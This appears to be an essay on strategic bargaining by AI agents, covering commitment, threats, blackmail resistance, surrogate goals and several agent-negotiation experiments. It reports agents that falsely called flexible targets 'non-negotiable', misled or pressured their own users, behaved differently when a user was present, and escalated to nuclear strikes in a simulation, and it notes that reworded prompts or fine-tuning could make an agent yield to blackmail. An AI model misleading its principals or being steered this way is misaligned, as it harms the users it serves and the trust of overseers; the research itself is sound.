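| Its developer trained it to refuse | Anyone who can retrain it, and sometimes a rival who finds the right words | Examples and computing time, or some persistence | How it behaves in tests |
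| Its owner announced a policy | The owner | Some reputation, if anyone finds out | What the owner did in the past |

As with North's lease, an incapacity that is cheap to undo gives little protection. If a technician could, for $50, authorise North's agent to agree to early closing, East could still make his threat. The missing authority helps North only if restoring it would be expensive or take longer than East's deadline allows. A spending limit is therefore stronger if a bank enforces it and takes a week to change it.

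Training is harder to reverse than a setting, but reversing it may not require the original developer. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to change how GPT-3.5, an old model, responded to certain threats. A customer who can train a model to respond differently to threats could presumably also train it to give in. A blackmailer may not even need to retrain the model, since Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt. If the first message fails, the blackmailer can try many others, though none will get money out of an agent that has no access to it.

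An announced policy of not paying leaves the agent able to pay, so it is only as credible as the owner's record of keeping to its policies. The US policy of making no concessions to terrorists had this weakness.

### Agents that read each other's code

A rival who could read the agent's code would have much less to guess about. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzed games in which each player submits a computer program to play for him, and each program can read the others. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

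If North and East played the hotel's prisoner's dilemma only once, both would ordinarily cheat and get 1. Now suppose each man submits this program to a shared computer:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each man gets 3. If East submits anything else, the texts differ and North's program cheats. East can then get at most 1, so he has no reason to change his program, and neither does North. The program makes cooperation possible in a single round, with no court and no later month in which to punish a cheat.

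Tennenholtz extended this to games with any number of players and choices. Each player can get at least a certain payoff even when all the others try to minimize it. Any combination of choices that gives every player at least this minimum can be an equilibrium between programs. Each program makes its choice from that combination if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs minimize that player's payoff.

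This result allows more than one outcome in the evening trade. East can hold North's earnings to zero by cutting his prices, and North can hold East's to $1,000 by staying open. One pair of matching programs can therefore make North close at six, so that he earns $1,000 and East earns $2,000. Another pair can keep North open until nine, with the earnings reversed. If East submits the first program and North the second, the texts differ, so each program punishes the other man. North stays open, East cuts his prices, and neither earns anything. Even agents that read each other perfectly can make conflicting commitments if their owners have to write them at the same time.

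Comparing texts is also very strict, since one extra space in East's program would make North's program cheat. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does. Programs of this kind respond the same way to any two programs that behave the same. But they need some way to stop, because two programs that each waited for the other's decision would wait forever.

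Both approaches assume that the program on display is the one that will act. Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures this. If North instead emailed East a file, East would have to trust that North's agent was running the program in it.

### What a rival can learn about a language model

Anyone who reads Tennenholtz's program knows what it will do. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusted in training, and nobody can reliably work out from them whether the model would pay a ransom. The model may also behave differently with a different prompt or different tools, so East would need to see those too. He will probably see very little, since the developers of many leading models keep the weights secret. Oesterheld and colleagues could not even obtain the probabilities that most of these models assign to their possible answers.

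East could compare his agent's weights with those of North's agent without understanding either set. If both men used the same model, prompt and scaffold, East could confirm it by checking that the files matched. He would then know that North's agent was a copy of his own, but that would help only if he knew what his own agent would do under threat.

One alternative is to take the decision away from the model. A rule that blocks every payment above $500 may need only a few lines of ordinary code in the harness, which an inspector can read. Somebody still has to vouch that the harness is in use. Reid and colleagues describe shared environments in which several organisations run their agents under agreed rules. The operator of such a marketplace could do the job of Tennenholtz's shared computer. The open internet has no central authority to do this, and Reid and colleagues warn that controls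 there move further out of the deploying organisation's reach.

The other alternative is to test the agent many times. An agent that gives in to 1% of threats has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without giving in, so a clean record of that length does not quite rule out a 1% failure rate. A trained refusal with that failure rate would still deter East, because his threat is worth making only if the chance that North gives in is above one half. But it could attract a blackmailer who can send automated threats at a cost of 1 each and demand 200, since he would receive 2 on average for every 1 he spends.

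### Hidden instructions

Economists studied people who send someone else to bargain for them long before AI agents existed. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that a person can commit himself by sending an agent with irreversible instructions, an idea it traces to Schelling. The house buyer could hire an agent, order her to pay no more than $16,000, and make himself unreachable.

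However, the order doesn't help the buyer if the seller cannot see it, because the seller must then name his price without knowing the agent's limit. Suppose he names $19,000. The buyer gains $1,000 if his agent may pay up to $20,000, but nothing if the agent must stop at $16,000. Since a secret limit cannot influence the price, the buyer does better without one. The seller can work this out, so he has no reason to believe that a limit he cannot see exists.

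Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments when two conditions hold. The first is that everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting her to work hard. The second is that the agent has the same preferences over income and effort as her employer. Katz thought these conditions would typically not hold. If they don't, terms an employer included only to motivate the agent, or to share risk with her, may also commit her in dealings with others. For example, a seller who knows that buyers' agents in his town usually earn a bonus only on prices below $17,000 may expect any such agent to lose interest above that price, even if he never sees her contract.

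If a company caps what all its AI agents can spend because it fears fraud and software errors, a blackmailer might guess that the cap exists without seeing it. He has less reason to believe in a secret cap meant only to deter blackmailers.

A hidden delegate can harm the bargainer who uses one. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that visible delegates helped both proposers and responders, but that when the proposer could not observe the responder's delegation, it reduced the responder's share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. If people come to think of AI agents as accommodating, a customer with a stubborn agent may likewise get worse offers unless he can show that it is stubborn.

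Proposers gained from using delegates whether delegation was optional or required, even though the delegates did not commit them to anything. Delegation therefore has some effect unrelated to commitment. For example, responders may blame a proposer less for an offer that someone else made, much as they forgave ignorant proposers in the Cologne experiment.

### Slightly unreliable observation

A rival who inspects an AI agent will usually get only partial information about it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors in observation eliminate the advantage of committing first. By this argument, an incapacity that the rival can observe with 99% accuracy could be worth much less than one he can observe perfectly.

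Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built an experiment on a game like Bagwell's. A leader chooses first and a follower second. The experiment used neutral labels, but the payoffs resemble those of two firms in the same market. In German marks, with the leader's payoff first, they are:

| | Follower gives way | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
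| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's move, she gives way when the leader expands and competes when the leader holds back. The leader therefore expands and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Now suppose the follower's report of the leader's choice is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that he expands, she gives way even if the report is that he held back, because she dismisses it as an error. But he could then get 6.40 by secretly holding back, so she cannot be certain that he expands. If she is certain that he holds back, she competes regardless of the report, and holding back is then his best choice. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it gives the leader 3.20, the same as if she could not see his choice at all.

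*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a 1997 reply by Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens, showed that the result depends on ruling out random choices. With an error rate of 1%, there is another equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower always gives way after a report that he expanded. After a report that he held back, she thinks the report is equally likely to be right or wrong, and gives way about 49% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation.

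Huck and Müller's data fit this reply much better than they fit Bagwell's prediction. Huck and Müller ran the game with 40 students in each of three versions, for five rounds with a new partner each round. With an error rate of 1%, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the last. With an error rate of 10%, 7 expanded in the first round and 14 in the last. In a longer session with the same error rate, the number rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly acted as if the report were true, and the leaders learned to rely on this. Inexperienced leaders facing a noticeable error rate behaved more as Bagwell expected, so an unfamiliar kind of commitment may have little effect at first.

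The logic also suggests that a rival should doubt an incapacity if the bargainer would gain by secretly removing it. Bagwell's leader is tempted to hold back in secret because he would gain by it. If East is sure that North's lease contains the clause and so makes no threat, North earns $2,000 with or without the clause and gains nothing by secretly removing it. But if the clause also cost him $10 a week in some other way, he would want to remove it, and East would have to allow for that. An AI agent with no access to money cannot pay ransoms, but it cannot pay suppliers either, so its owner may be tempted to restore the access quietly. An incapacity is easier to believe in if it does not hinder the owner's ordinary business.

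Checking also takes effort. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, commitment becomes worthless in many standard games with fully rational players. A follower who is sure of what the leader did won't bother to check, and a leader whom nobody checks can do as he likes. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational.

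In later models, the value of commitment depends on what information the follower can buy. In Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), the follower chooses how precise a report to buy, and one equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* finds that this value disappears if the follower pays to observe the leader's effort, but can survive if she pays to observe how effective that effort was. For AI agents, the value of commitment may therefore depend largely on whether a trusted inspector publishes test results for free or each rival has to pay for its own tests.

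### How a user's presence changes an agent

Testing an agent doesn't help a rival much if the agent behaves differently outside the tests. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate either alone, working from written preferences, or with the option of consulting a user simulated by another language model. The negotiations were otherwise identical. They ran 11,200 of them with eight models and seven games, including sales of a car and a bicycle and the division of camping supplies.

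Agents with a user obtained 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They also made smaller concessions and more often presented a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit, doing so in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% without a user. In one case, the user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". The house buyer similarly claims that he cannot pay more, but he has made a bet that backs his claim, and the agent had not.

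Suppose that one agent in ten has a fixed limit and always says so, and that the other nine falsely claim one at the rates in the study. Of the agents that claimed a fixed limit, about 79% would be telling the truth when they worked alone, but only about 39% when their users joined in. A rival who had learned to trust such claims from agents working alone would usually be wrong to trust them once users were involved.

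The false claims brought the agents little benefit, since they had almost no relation to the payout. Agents also misled or improperly pressured their own users in 14.3% of negotiations when the user took a full part. When the user answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in payout disappeared, but the rate was still 8.6%. With a fully involved user, the rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, so we may learn very little about one model by testing another.

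None of the games tested whether an agent would give in to blackmail, and real users may affect agents differently from simulated ones. Agents with a user also had to ask for preferences that agents without one found in their prompts, so the user's presence was not the only difference between them. Still, the study gives a rival good reason to test an agent under the conditions in which he will meet it, though he may be unable to if he cannot tell whether its user is present.

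### Refusing without being unable

An agent that could pay may be as safe as one that couldn't if everyone can predict that it won't. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, offers a reason for an agent to refuse predictably. It holds that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other people's predictions of the agent.

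Suppose a blackmailer demands 30 and threatens a harm of 100, which would cost her 10 to carry out. Once she has bound herself to the threat and made the demand, an agent that considers only the consequences of its next act will pay, because losing 30 is better than losing 100. But if she can predict how agents decide, she will threaten only those that would pay, since threatening the others would just cost her 10. The procedure that pays therefore loses 30 and the one that refuses loses nothing, so the theory recommends refusing. This holds even after a threat has arrived, because an agent that would give in at that point is the kind she threatens.

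The argument depends on how well the blackmailer predicts. If she is wrong with probability *e*, an agent that refuses loses 100 whenever she mistakes it for one that pays, or 100*e* on average. An agent that pays loses 30 whenever she recognises it, or 30(1 − *e*) on average. Refusing is better only if *e* is below 3/13, or about 23%. A blackmailer facing an unfamiliar language model might easily be wrong more often than that.

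She may also threaten every agent without predicting which will pay. She gains 30 from each that pays and loses 10 on each that refuses, so she profits if more than a quarter pay. Agents that always refuse then suffer because others pay, like poor travellers whom kidnappers cannot tell from rich ones.

A more basic objection is that the threatener may commit herself first. She could adopt a rule of making and carrying out threats whatever she predicts the agent will do, and an agent that faces such a rule loses less by paying. A defender of the theory can answer that she would adopt the rule only if she expected it to make agents pay, so agents that refuse anyway remove her reason for adopting it. But the threatener can argue in the same way that agents would refuse only if they expected refusal to stop her. If both sides hold to their rules, she carries out the threat and they lose 100 and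 10. Predictability therefore protects the agent only if the threatener responds to the agent's disposition, rather than the agent responding to hers.

Unlike an agent with an empty account, an agent disposed to refuse threats can still pay its suppliers. But it has to distinguish a demand backed by a threat from an ordinary bill, and a blackmailer can try to disguise one as the other. It also has to keep refusing when paying would reduce the loss from 100 to 30 and the blackmailer can argue for paying, a temptation that an agent with no money does not have to resist.

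### Going around the agent

A blackmailer who cannot get money from an agent can write to its principal. If North has a bank account but his agent doesn't, the agent's incapacity protects him only as long as the blackmailer can't reach him or he can't pay either. Approval checkpoints make the principal easier to reach, since an agent that must refer large payments to a person will pass the blackmailer's demand on to that person.

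The principal can also make threats that his agent cannot. Suppose East's agent, which cannot threaten anyone, is negotiating with North over the $10,000 hotel contract. If East can bind himself to a smear campaign and tell North about it, East still gets $6,500 and North $3,500, as if the agent had made the threat. In that case, the agent's inability to make threats does not protect North.

An agent's inability to threaten therefore changes the bargain only if the principal is also unable or unwilling to threaten, or cannot step in before the deal is done. A principal whose agent makes a thousand small deals a day has no time to threaten each counterparty separately, but he could publish one threat to all of them.

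## AI agents that cannot threaten, against rivals that can

Suppose North and East leave the hotel contract to their AI agents and have no time to step in. The contract is again worth $10,000 to the two of them together, and a smear campaign would cost the attacker $1,000 and the victim $4,000. East's agent can bind itself in advance to run a campaign if the talks fail. North's share now depends on what his own agent can do.

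### Armed, flexible and firm agents

An *armed* agent can threaten a smear campaign and can also give way. A *flexible* agent can give way but cannot threaten. A *firm* agent cannot threaten either, but it visibly cannot accept less than 5. North's gains with each are:

| North's agent | East's agent can threaten | East's agent cannot threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 5 | 6.5 |
| Flexible | 3.5 | 5 |
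| Firm | 5, or −4 after a clash | 5 |

The figures for the armed and flexible agents follow from Nash's rule that the two sides divide their gains from agreement equally. The firm agent has the same protection that North's lease gave him. East's agent can see that a threat would fail, so it makes none and settles for half the contract.

But East's agent may already have bound itself to attack unless East gets 6.5. The firm agent cannot accept the remaining 3.5, so there is no deal, the campaign goes ahead, and North ends up with −4. If such clashes occur with probability *q*, the firm agent gets on average

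5(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 5 − 9*q*.

The firm agent averages more than the flexible agent's 3.5 as long as *q*, the chance of a clash, is below one in six. It averages 4.1 when *q* is one in ten and 2.75 when *q* is one in four.

If East's agent cannot threaten, North gets 5 with either harmless design. By using an agent that cannot threaten, he gives up only the chance to take an extra 1.5 from a defenceless rival.

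These numbers depend on several assumptions. If East's agent cannot bind itself, North's agent can ignore its threats and get 5 even if it is flexible. If East's agent can bind itself to a final demand as well as to an attack, it can demand the whole 10. A flexible agent would accept, because getting 0 is better than getting −4. The firm agent would then be better if fewer than five talks in nine ended in a clash.

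The limit of 5 also has to suit the contract. If the hotel cut its order so that the contract was worth only 4, a firm agent could not make any deal, whereas a flexible one would still get 0.5. A limit of 6 could win more than a limit of 5 if East's agent had no limit, since East would rather keep 4 than nothing. But East may give his agent a limit too, and 5 is the highest limit that both agents can have and still agree.

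Finally, East's agent has to know about the limit and take it into account, so *q* depends partly on how well AI agents judge each other.

### GPT-5.2's restraint in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead fictional nuclear powers through a series of crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both sides announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one, without seeing the other's choice for that turn. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

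Nine games had no stated deadline. GPT-5.2 played four of them against other models and lost all four, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline.

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's losses in the open-ended games to the credibility it had earned for "passivity". The models regularly rated how reliably their opponents followed through, and GPT-5.2 received the top rating for resolve 51% of the time, more often than either rival. But in the open-ended games it mostly announced restraint and then showed it. Schelling's threatener wants the other side to believe that he will do harm, whereas GPT-5.2's opponents became confident that it would not, so they could escalate with little fear of the response. It lost these games despite having more nuclear strength than its opponents.

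In its private notes from one game, Claude recorded that GPT-5.2 had twice announced nuclear moves and then done something milder, and called it a bluffer. That description is hard to reconcile with a reputation for keeping one's word, but both led Claude to predict that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

With a deadline, this forecast could be disastrously wrong. Payne scored every action on a scale that the models could not see, where 450 was the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 was all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had cited its habit of restraint and predicted a conventional attack. (The simulation included random accidents, and one of them turned these strikes into all-out war.)

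GPT-5.2 was therefore restrained but still able to threaten. It had nuclear weapons in every game, and it won under deadlines by using or threatening to use them, which a harmless agent could not have done. Only the open-ended games provide evidence of how rivals might treat an agent they expect not to retaliate, and in those games the rivals took advantage of GPT-5.2.

Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rules penalised restraint directly. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. GPT-5.2 would have lost territory by holding back even if its opponents had formed no opinion of it. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the two sides had no equivalent of the hotel contract to share. In a contest of pure conflict, an incapacity can never help a player who faces a rational opponent,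 so a simulation scored this way was unlikely to show a benefit from harmlessness, whatever the models did.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The deadlines also came with different stories. In one, both sides learned that whoever struck first would probably survive, so the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour may have been a response to the story as well as the deadline. Newer models have replaced all three.

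The simulation raises doubt about the value of threats against AI opponents. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signals to strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Against an opponent like that, a threat by East's agent would usually fail to win the extra 1.5 and would often lead to a campaign that hurt both sides.

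Restrained players did much better against each other than one did against an aggressive rival. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one side slowly lost territory. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were used on the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. This fits the idea that a player loses little by being harmless if its rival is harmless too, but each model played itself only once.

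### Toughness and claimed weakness in ordinary deals

Both sides usually have something to gain in a commercial negotiation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this kind of bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents haggled with one another without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

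The company ran four copies of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were large compared with the median price of $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. North might likewise not notice if his agent's incapacity were costing him money.

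Some employees asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more, but they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the remaining effect was not significant once Anthropic controlled for this.

Pan and colleagues, using newer models, found that agents with a user present made more aggressive opening offers on average, and that such offers went with higher payouts across their games. The gains from having a user were concentrated in games about a single sum of money. They averaged about 36% in a simple sale, but were not significant in two games where players divided several kinds of goods. The two studies may agree more than they seem to, because in both, the figure an agent asked for seems to have mattered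 more than how toughly it talked.

Neither study lets us estimate how much the ability to threaten helps a bargainer. An agent in *Project Deal* could refuse an offer but had no way to harm the other side. Instructing an agent to be aggressive also doesn't commit it, because it can stop being aggressive when the other side holds out. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at a single company, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially adversarial. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 as its leading model.

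*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested weakness more directly by telling models how strong or weak their bargaining positions were. A weak seller, for example, had poorer alternatives and less time than a strong one. The models mostly ignored this information. Weak sellers should in theory ask for less, but those using models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series still opened at $235,000, the top of the range. Many final prices were also at one edge of the range.

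If agents pay so little attention to each side's alternatives, Nash's figures may predict their deals poorly. A flexible agent might not lose its 1.5, because neither side would adjust its demands to the threat. But a firm agent would be in more danger, because a rival that overlooks its limit may start a clash. The GPT-4.1 models are now old, so repeating the test on current models would be valuable.

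### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

The firm agent protects North by refusing, but when refusal fails, North suffers the whole smear campaign. A *surrogate goal*, an idea Tobias Baumann described in 2017, is meant to reduce that harm. It is an extra goal that a principal gives his agent so that rivals will threaten something the principal doesn't care about.

For example, North could tell his agent to object as much to East burning $1,000 of East's own money as to a smear campaign, which would also cost East $1,000. East's agent can then threaten to burn the money, and North's agent is as likely to give way as it was when threatened with a smear campaign. But if the talks fail and East's agent carries out the new threat, North loses nothing from it.

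Suppose the talks fail one time in ten, whichever agent North uses, and that East's agent then does what it threatened:

| North's agent | North's average | East's average |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 2.75 | 5.75 |
| Flexible, with a surrogate goal | 3.15 | 5.75 |
| Firm | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The surrogate goal gains North 0.4 without leaving East worse off. The firm agent gains North more but leaves East worse off, so East has a reason to bind his agent early or look for another partner. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an important advantage of surrogate goals over committing an agent never to give in. They add that the principal doesn't need to judge how strong his bargaining position is, as he would if he tried to buy the threatener off. But North still gets only 3.5 when the talks succeed, because a surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless without making successful ones less profitable.

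East's agent also has to believe that the burning money will bother North's agent. Even then, it has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to the threat of a smear campaign, since both cost East the same and work equally well. North could give it a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to smear campaigns. But if East's agent overlooked the surrogate goal, this change would make a damaging failure more likely.

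The two threats must have equally bad consequences for East. A smear campaign might bring a lawsuit or damage his reputation, while burning his own money would upset no one. If fear of a lawsuit would have stopped East from threatening a campaign, North would have got 5 without a surrogate goal. With one, East can threaten to burn money instead, and North gets 3.5. This resembles the factory owner's guarantee, where improving one of the neighbour's options removed his protection.

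In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experimental test of surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn an equal amount of its own money in the surrogate version. A model with the surrogate goal should be as likely to give in to the second threat as it was to the first before it was given that goal.

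They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
- A variant of this procedure used a model that they had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

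The three-step procedure used a separate conversation for each step, so that the model would respond without seeing the surrogate threat. A model that knows the threat is harmless may sensibly ignore it, and the threatener would then have no reason to use it.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt was much less accurate. But a surrogate goal should not affect the agent's other decisions. If North's agent started spending his money to stop strangers from burning theirs, he might lose more than he would to threats. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios about burning money without any threat, the three-step procedure changed the model's choices by roughly 1% to 5%, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, and Oesterheld and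 colleagues judged it the best method overall.

The fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared, and used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. The other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old too. Because GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, the basic three-step procedure produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

In early trials, some models almost never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts to get more varied and sensible responses. The methods had to copy behaviour shaped by these prompts, so the rates at which the models gave in are weak evidence of how an ordinary AI agent would react to blackmail.

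The experiment showed that a model can respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one. But nobody played the threatener, so it did not test whether a rival would believe that the model responds this way, or would choose the harmless threat. The models could also only give in or not. A real target of a smear campaign might respond with advertisements of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

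### Possible gains from being harmless

A flexible agent gets 3.5 from each deal with an armed rival, compared with an armed agent's 5. If agents lose nothing when talks fail, the flexible agent would have to make about 43% more deals to earn as much. It might make that many if other agents preferred a partner that could not hurt them.

The closest evidence comes from a contest among friendly and domineering agents. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. Another model scored the instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached significantly more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more.

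Where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, the extra deals more than made up for this, and the warm agents earned more overall. The other agents also rated them as better to negotiate with, which could help a company that hopes for repeat business. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in another bargaining experiment, which compared humans with language models. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while the humans conceded less and were refused more often. Both groups created about the same total value.

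But an agent that talks warmly may still be able to do harm. None of the agents in the contest could attack anyone, and they couldn't choose their partners because the organisers matched everyone with everyone. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore show that an agreeable manner can bring in more deals, at least with a small model that is now out of date, but not that agents seek out partners who can't threaten them.

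A harmless agent might also gain by removing a rival's reason to strike first. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. He used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, with 80 games in each of four versions:

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
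| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told that there were ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that could send messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, many of the agents' private explanations argued for attacking as a precaution, and with three agents the explanations put more emphasis on pre-emption and vulnerability. This suggests that reassurance could be valuable. Attacks fell when agents could send messages, which seems to support this too. But an agent could read its rival's message only in the following round, and nearly all of the attacks in that version came in the first round. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from agents knowing that they would be able to talk, rather than from anything a rival had told them.

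Every agent in every version could attack, so the experiment did not measure the effect of being harmless. The payoffs would also have given a harmless agent little protection. Chupilkin told the agents that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. An agent that accepts this ranking has a reason to attack a harmless rival even if it feels safe.

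A rival that prefers a successful attack to peace ranks those outcomes as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that a player can sometimes get others to cooperate by ruling out some of his own threats, but that no such one-sided commitment produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Disarming can help only if the rival prefers peace to a successful attack, as with Schelling's two countries.

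A direct test could use Chupilkin's game with peace ranked first. In some games both agents could attack, and in others only one could. The armed agent would know in only some of the one-sided games that its rival was harmless. If fear causes the attacks, they should become rarer when the armed agent knows this and hardly change when it doesn't. Running the same games with the original ranking would show how often an armed agent attacks a harmless one for gain.

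Measuring the effect on prices would require another experiment. In a market like *Project Deal*, some agents could be able to spend $1 of their budget to destroy $4 of someone else's, and everyone could be free to choose whom to deal with. The experiment could measure how much agents without this power lose on each deal and how many extra partners they attract. None of the experiments described above disarmed one agent while leaving its rival armed, so the expected loss of 1.5 and the possible gains have not yet been tested directly.
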